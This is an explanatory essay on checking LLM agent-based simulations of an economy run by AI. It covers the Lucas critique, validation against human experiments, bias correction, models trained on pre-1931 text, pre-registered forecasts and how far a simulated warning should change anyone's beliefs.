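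## How could a simulated warning be checked before the event?

Suppose a research team runs the experiment on government revenue, and the simulated ministers stop responding to citizens once AI companies pay the taxes. No economy has run without human labour, so the team would have no real data to compare with this result, unlike Verasight, which could check its simulated voters against real data after the election. Waiting for such an economy to exist would defeat the purpose of a warning.

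Researchers can still check parts of the simulation, but each check tests a situation that differs from the one the warning is about. Economists have worried about this kind of difference for fifty years.

### The Lucas critique

Many economists once took the Phillips curve to mean that a government could lower unemployment by accepting a little more inflation. As arpitrage and Imas recount in *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, this failed in the 1970s. Workers and firms came to expect inflation and changed their behaviour, which led to high inflation and high unemployment together.

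Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), explained the general problem. The forecasting models of the time had roughly this form:

next year's economy = F(this year's economy, policy, θ, chance)

Here θ is a set of numbers that describe how people respond, such as how much of a pay rise they spend. Economists estimate θ from past data, then use it to calculate the effects of a new policy. But people's responses depend on their expectations, which depend on the policy. A new policy can therefore change θ, and past data won't show by how much.

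Household spending was one of Lucas's examples. Suppose, with invented figures, that pay rises have usually been permanent and households have spent $80 of every extra $100. A model that assumes they will spend the same share of a one-off bonus will be badly wrong if they spend only $10 of every $100. Job losses raise the same difficulty. Someone who loses a job today usually expects to find another and can live on savings for a while. If AI did nearly all the work, that person might not expect to find another job and might cut spending much more. We couldn't estimate how much more from records of past layoffs.

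Lucas also argued that good short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can simulate a policy nobody has tried. Forecasters can keep adjusting θ to recent data and predict the next quarter well without knowing how people would behave under different rules. So even if ConsumerSim predicted consumer confidence perfectly for the next two years, that wouldn't show it could simulate an economy without jobs.

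### Do language models escape it?

An LLM agent has one advantage over a fixed θ because it can respond to a description of the new situation. If researchers state in the prompt that no employer is likely to hire again, the agent can cut its spending without anyone estimating a new θ.

Karten and colleagues claim that regular elections in their simulation mitigate the Lucas critique, because the rules can then change along with the economy. This is only a partial answer, because the critique concerns whether the agents respond to policy as people would. The same small Llama model makes the workers' decisions before and after every election, so elections don't make those responses more realistic.

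A language model learned its responses from text written by people who lived under the old rules. It will also respond to new rules, but nobody knows whether people would respond the same way.

Two experiments with simpler systems suggest that accuracy depends a lot on how far conditions are from familiar ones. arpitrage and Imas trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on data from a standard textbook model of the economy, then tested it on policy settings that were not in its training data. It generally got the initial direction and rough size of the economy's response right, and its errors were about a tenth of those from the kind of regression Lucas criticised. But its predictions swung up and down too much, and they conclude that Lucas's critique "does still bind". They had also given the transformer an unfair advantage by supplying the economy's parameters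 and the shocks. A later version without this information still beat a standard statistical method.

*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) tested networks further from their training data. The networks had learned how several textbook economies develop from one period to the next. They were accurate in normal conditions, but after extreme shocks their errors could be about 40 times as large. Adding artificial data on rare events and untried policies roughly halved the errors after extreme shocks for the more flexible networks, and helped far more with policies that pushed the economy outside the range of the original data. However, Xu generated the artificial data from the same theory that defined the right answers, and nobody has an equally reliable theory of an AI-run economy.

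Neither experiment used LLM agents, so their results are only suggestive. Agents that play AI systems also pose a different problem. A researcher can test a real shopping assistant under new rules, but its developer may retrain it once those rules take effect.

### Reproduce an old experiment, then predict a new one

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) check their agents in two stages. They first adjust the agents until their behavior reproduces the results of published experiments with people. They then use the same agents to predict the outcome of an experiment that the original researchers never ran.

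In one published experiment, an observer sees a player keep all of $10 instead of sharing it, and can pay $2 to take $6 away from that player. A newcomer then decides how much money to entrust to the observer. People entrust more to observers who punished.

Without personas, every simulated observer punished. Personas produced some variety, but simulated newcomers trusted punishers no more than others until Cross and colleagues added a prompt about what kind of person the newcomers were dealing with. The newcomers then sent punishers about 22% more, though the estimated effect was only a little over half the size of the human one. The amounts they sent to punishers also varied only about a third as much as the amounts people sent.

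Cross and colleagues then tested the agents on a different published experiment, in which players pay into a group fund, gossip about each other and vote to exclude people. The agents that had passed the punishment test reproduced only three of the six human patterns. After the researchers added a prompt about maximising long-term earnings, the agents reproduced five.

That initial failure may be the most useful result in the paper. Both experiments involve small groups, small sums and the temptation to be selfish, yet agents that had passed one test missed half of the next. An economy run by AI differs from either experiment much more than the two experiments differ from each other. Adding prompts until the agents match is also risky, because with enough prompts, some combination will fit by luck.

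Testing a simulation on new predictions guards against a lucky match with known results. Cross and colleagues' agents, which all used GPT-4o, predicted that 64.8% of observers would punish when others could see it, but only 48.9% when nobody would know. They also predicted that a discussion before each round would increase payments into the fund. Cross and colleagues hadn't tested either prediction on people. If human volunteers later produced similar results, that would be much better evidence than another successful replication, because the model couldn't have read the answer.

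Researchers could do the same for questions of power by paying volunteers to play a ruler and subjects, making the ruler's income depend on the subjects' work in only half of the games, and publishing the agents' predictions beforehand. That would provide human data on a small version of the problem, but volunteers who lose $20 in a laboratory may not behave like people who have lost their livelihoods.

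### Correct the answers with a small human sample

Another approach accepts that the agents are biased and measures the bias. Hullman and colleagues describe several methods for combining many simulated answers with a few real ones. For an average, one of them is

estimate = H − λ × (M₁ − M₂)

H is the average answer from a sample of real people. M₁ is the model's average prediction for those people, and M₂ is its average prediction for a much larger group from the same population. The weight λ sets how much the simulated answers count.

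Suppose researchers ask 200 workers whether they would join a strike, and 40% say yes. The model predicts 25% for these 200 workers and 28% for 10,000 others. With λ = 1, the estimate is

40 − (25 − 28) = 43%

The model was 15 points too low where researchers could check it, so they add 15 points to its estimate of 28%. If they set λ, the weight on the model, to 0, they ignore the model and report 40%. In practice they choose the λ that makes the estimate most precise. A poor model then does little harm if the sample is large enough, but it doesn't help much either.

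Adding simulated decisions to human data has so far brought modest gains in precision. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and colleagues that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. At best, the combined data gave estimates as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have given, so it took almost 80 simulated decisions to add as much precision as one more human decision.

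Leaving the bias uncorrected can be much worse. In another cited demonstration, a model labelled data with 90% accuracy, but conclusions drawn from its labels could be off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when a model's errors are related to what the researcher is studying. If it overestimates young workers' support for a strike and underestimates older workers' support, the overall average may be right while the gap between the two groups is badly wrong.

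The correction needs real people in the relevant situation. Researchers can ask today's workers about a strike against today's employers, but they can't survey citizens whose state no longer needs them. The formula also corrects the answer to only one question, whereas agents in a simulated economy make thousands of decisions that affect each other. By the hundredth month, they face prices and laws that no survey covered. Researchers could pause the simulation there, give volunteers the same descriptions the agents received, and compare the volunteers' choices with the agents'. This would catch some errors, though the volunteers would still only be imagining the situation.

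### Models that know nothing after 1930

Large economic changes in the past are a flawed test for a simulation, because a modern language model has already read how they turned out. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured this by giving models only a date, asking about economic growth, and scoring the answers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models with no text from after the date still scored up to 0.64, because they had picked up general expectations about dates and eras. Most modern models beat them on the same questions, which means they remembered which years had strong growth. A model that scores 0.6 on such a test therefore hasn't shown any ability to forecast, even though it beats guessing.

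David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, wants to avoid the problem by training models only on old text. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he described training a model on text up to 1930 and measuring how much probability it gives to real headlines from 1940. Researchers would improve their forecasting method until it does well on the past, then apply the same method to a model trained on text up to 2025 and ask about 2035.

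Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released such a model in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on books, newspapers, patents and other English text from before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...*, its output describes a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world with steamships and penny novels.

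Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how poorly talkie predicted the wording. Its predictions were worse for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, after which the decline levelled off. This is a sensible first test, but part of the decline may come from new vocabulary. A stricter test would compare events that happened with equally plausible events that didn't.

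Keeping later influences out of a model is also hard. Levine and colleagues found that talkie can give information about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany, probably because some documents had wrong dates or later footnotes. They also used Claude models to help train it for conversation, and an earlier, smaller version wrote in listicles after that training.

Other teams have built similar models. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, whose training text stops at 1913, and tests its knowledge of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The cutoff seems to have worked reasonably well. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several more, including ChronoGPT, which has a separate version for every year from 1999 to 2024, so researchers could ask the same question from 26 starting points. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues,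 2025) describes the accuracy of such models as a conservative lower bound, since none of it comes from remembering the outcome.

Models trained only on historical text may not yet be good enough to run a simulated economy. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language life between 1831 and 1930. Those trained only on historical text were best at recognising suitable answers but worse than commercial models at writing their own, which agents have to do. None was fully persuasive. Levine and colleagues estimate that there is enough old text to train a model as good as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be about as good as the one that ran EconAgent.

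Testing against dated events can also show when a simulation isn't worth running. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) used dated records of AI policies to test forecasts by agents that played the interested parties. Letting the agents talk for several rounds didn't improve the forecasts.

Even a perfect historical model couldn't test whether a simulation correctly predicts what happens when AI does most of the work, because people still did most of the work after 1930. If a simulation starting in 1930 predicted that tractors would replace farm workers, that would be a reason to trust it somewhat, but those workers could move to factories and offices. Testing a simulation on the decline of the English aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution would require a model whose training text ends in the 1700s, when people published far less.

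### Predict a market before it opens

Researchers can avoid the memory problem by predicting things that haven't happened yet. ConsumerSim did this with public opinion in the autumn of 2026, and registered its analysis in advance. Markets for AI agents would suit this method because companies are still building them and the results would arrive within months.

If a company plans to let shopping assistants trade on its website, a research team could simulate the market and deposit its predictions with a third party before trading opens. The team might predict that users with cheaper assistants will pay 5% to 15% more for the same goods, and that assistants will accept the first offer more than half the time. It should also register a simple forecast for comparison, such as no price difference. The simulation adds predictive value only if its predictions are more accurate than the simple forecast.

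This would test AI participants in their intended role. It would be a weaker test of agents that stand in for humans. Lucas's warning about short-term success also still applies, because the simulation's success might depend on the customers in this market having wages to spend and being able to go to court.

Publishing a warning can also make it harder to test. If the company reads that its assistants will overpay and fixes them before the opening, the prediction fails even though the simulation was right. Researchers can keep the predictions sealed, but this would be irresponsible if the harm were serious. They can instead predict what will happen if the company changes nothing, and simulate the fix as well.

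### How much should a warning change anyone's mind?

Imagine someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that governments funded by AI companies will stop responding to citizens. A simulation then shows exactly that. How much this should change the person's mind depends on two numbers. The hit rate is how often such a simulation shows the effect in worlds where it is real, and the false alarm rate is how often it shows the effect in worlds where it isn't. Bayes' rule combines them:

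new belief = (prior × hit rate) / (prior × hit rate + (1 − prior) × false alarm rate)

With a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 60%, this gives

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 36%

So a dramatic result barely changes the person's mind. If the false alarm rate is 20%, the same result raises the belief to 63%. These figures are invented, but they show why researchers should put as much effort into studying false alarms as into reproducing known effects.

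| False alarm rate | Belief if the simulation shows the effect | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 18% |
| 20% | 63% | 10% |

Actual false alarm rates could be very high. When Cui and colleagues reran 156 experiments, they found an effect in up to 81% of cases where there was one and up to 83% of cases where there was none. If a simulation had those highest rates, a warning from it would lower the belief slightly, from 30% to 29%.

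Nobody can measure the false alarm rate directly for an economy without human labour, but researchers can estimate it roughly by simulating changes that shouldn't matter. For example, they could switch a government from taxing citizens' wages to taxing their purchases. The government still depends on its citizens, so if the ministers stop responding to citizens in this simulation too, the alarm is probably false.

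### Ten runs of one model

Running the simulation again could raise confidence in a warning if the runs were independent. With a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 60% for each run, ten warnings in a row would then raise the estimated probability of the event from 30% to 88%.

But the runs aren't independent, because they share a model, a set of prompts and a program. Suppose the false alarm comes from the model's tendency to make citizens too docile. The citizens will be docile in all ten runs, so the belief should stay at 36%. Repeating a run shows whether the result was a fluke, but it can't reveal an error that every run shares.

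Using models from different companies is better than using models from one company, but ten models still don't provide ten independent checks, because they all learned from the web, either directly or through other models. Models trained on quite different text, such as talkie, might eventually provide more independent checks if they become capable enough.

Switching to a different language model also doesn't change the simulation's code or its list of permitted actions. The most convincing replication would be by a separate team that built its own simulation from a written description of the question, without seeing the first team's prompts or code.

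### How much should researchers claim?

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), Anthis and colleagues make the optimistic case. The method is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. Hullman and colleagues report that only one of the 53 studies in the Anthis team's review compared models with people on new scenarios.

Wu and colleagues (2026) want researchers to put bounds on their claims, partly because agents vary less than people. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites Wu and colleagues for this problem. It is a serious objection for questions about power, since revolts, like strikes, may depend on a few unusual people.

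Hullman and colleagues explain that agents need more than a good match with people to replace them in a study. The model must not have trained on the kind of scenario under study, and its errors must not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. Checking for such distortion requires human data, and a researcher with enough of it may no longer need the simulation.

They are more open to using simulations to choose which experiments to run with people, but the results can mislead even there. In one set of simulated social situations, agents got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right. The two they got wrong were among the smaller effects, and many effects in social science are small.

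Dave and colleagues make a bounded claim. They simulated the companies that build AI models, the organisations that test them, and their customers, regulators and investors. They asked whether keeping test questions secret makes test scores a better guide to customer satisfaction. In the simulation, it did for most tests but made a few worse. They present this as a hypothesis for others to check, not as a prediction. For their statistics, they rely on a version of the simulation in which written rules replace the language models.

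Duvenaud is enthusiastic about simulated "mini economies" but still calls them "very ridiculously oversimplified". So the optimists and the sceptics disagree less about the current quality of the simulations than the titles of their papers suggest. They still disagree mostly about which uses that quality can support, and different uses need very different amounts of proof.

### Four uses, from least proof to most

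| Use | Example | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding possibilities | Subjects overuse a shared resource because they expect their ruler to take it | The agents' decisions cause the result, and no prompt or formula asks for it |
| Comparing rules | A cap on what a ruler can take protects the resource better than no cap | The ranking holds across models, wordings and reasonable versions of the economy, and agrees with some human or real-market data |
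| Early indicators | Budgets stop following public opinion several years before turnout falls | The signal comes before the loss, rarely appears without it, and researchers can measure it in real countries |
| Forecasts | A 40% chance that citizens lose most of their influence by 2045 | A record of accurate registered forecasts across several large changes in how economies work |

Showing that an outcome is possible takes the least evidence, because one clear case can be enough. If someone claims that a peaceful society of AI agents could never exclude its weakest members, a single genuine counterexample is worth studying. The counterexample doesn't show how likely the outcome is, so the simulation's false alarm rate matters less.

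Comparing rules requires more checking, but some errors cancel out. If the agents are too greedy by the same amount under two sets of rules, the simulation may still rank the better set higher. The errors don't always cancel, though. In Chupilkin's markets, Gemini did better in bargaining than in a double auction, while the other three models did worse.

An early indicator has to work outside the simulation. Duvenaud says a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus is helping to develop a Gradual Disempowerment Index to track how much influence people are losing. Simulations could suggest what the index should include. But Duvenaud warns that the underlying claims are hard to measure, because someone has to define what it means for a group of people to want something. An indicator that often gives false alarms could also do harm, since people may have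 stopped paying attention by the time it is right.

Forecasts need the most checking because they give a probability for the outcome itself. If a team gives many different events a 40% chance, about 40% of them should happen. The end of human labour can happen only once, so the team would have to build its record on smaller changes, such as new tax systems or the arrival of shopping agents. Even an excellent record would not answer Lucas's question, because people would still have had jobs during all of those changes.
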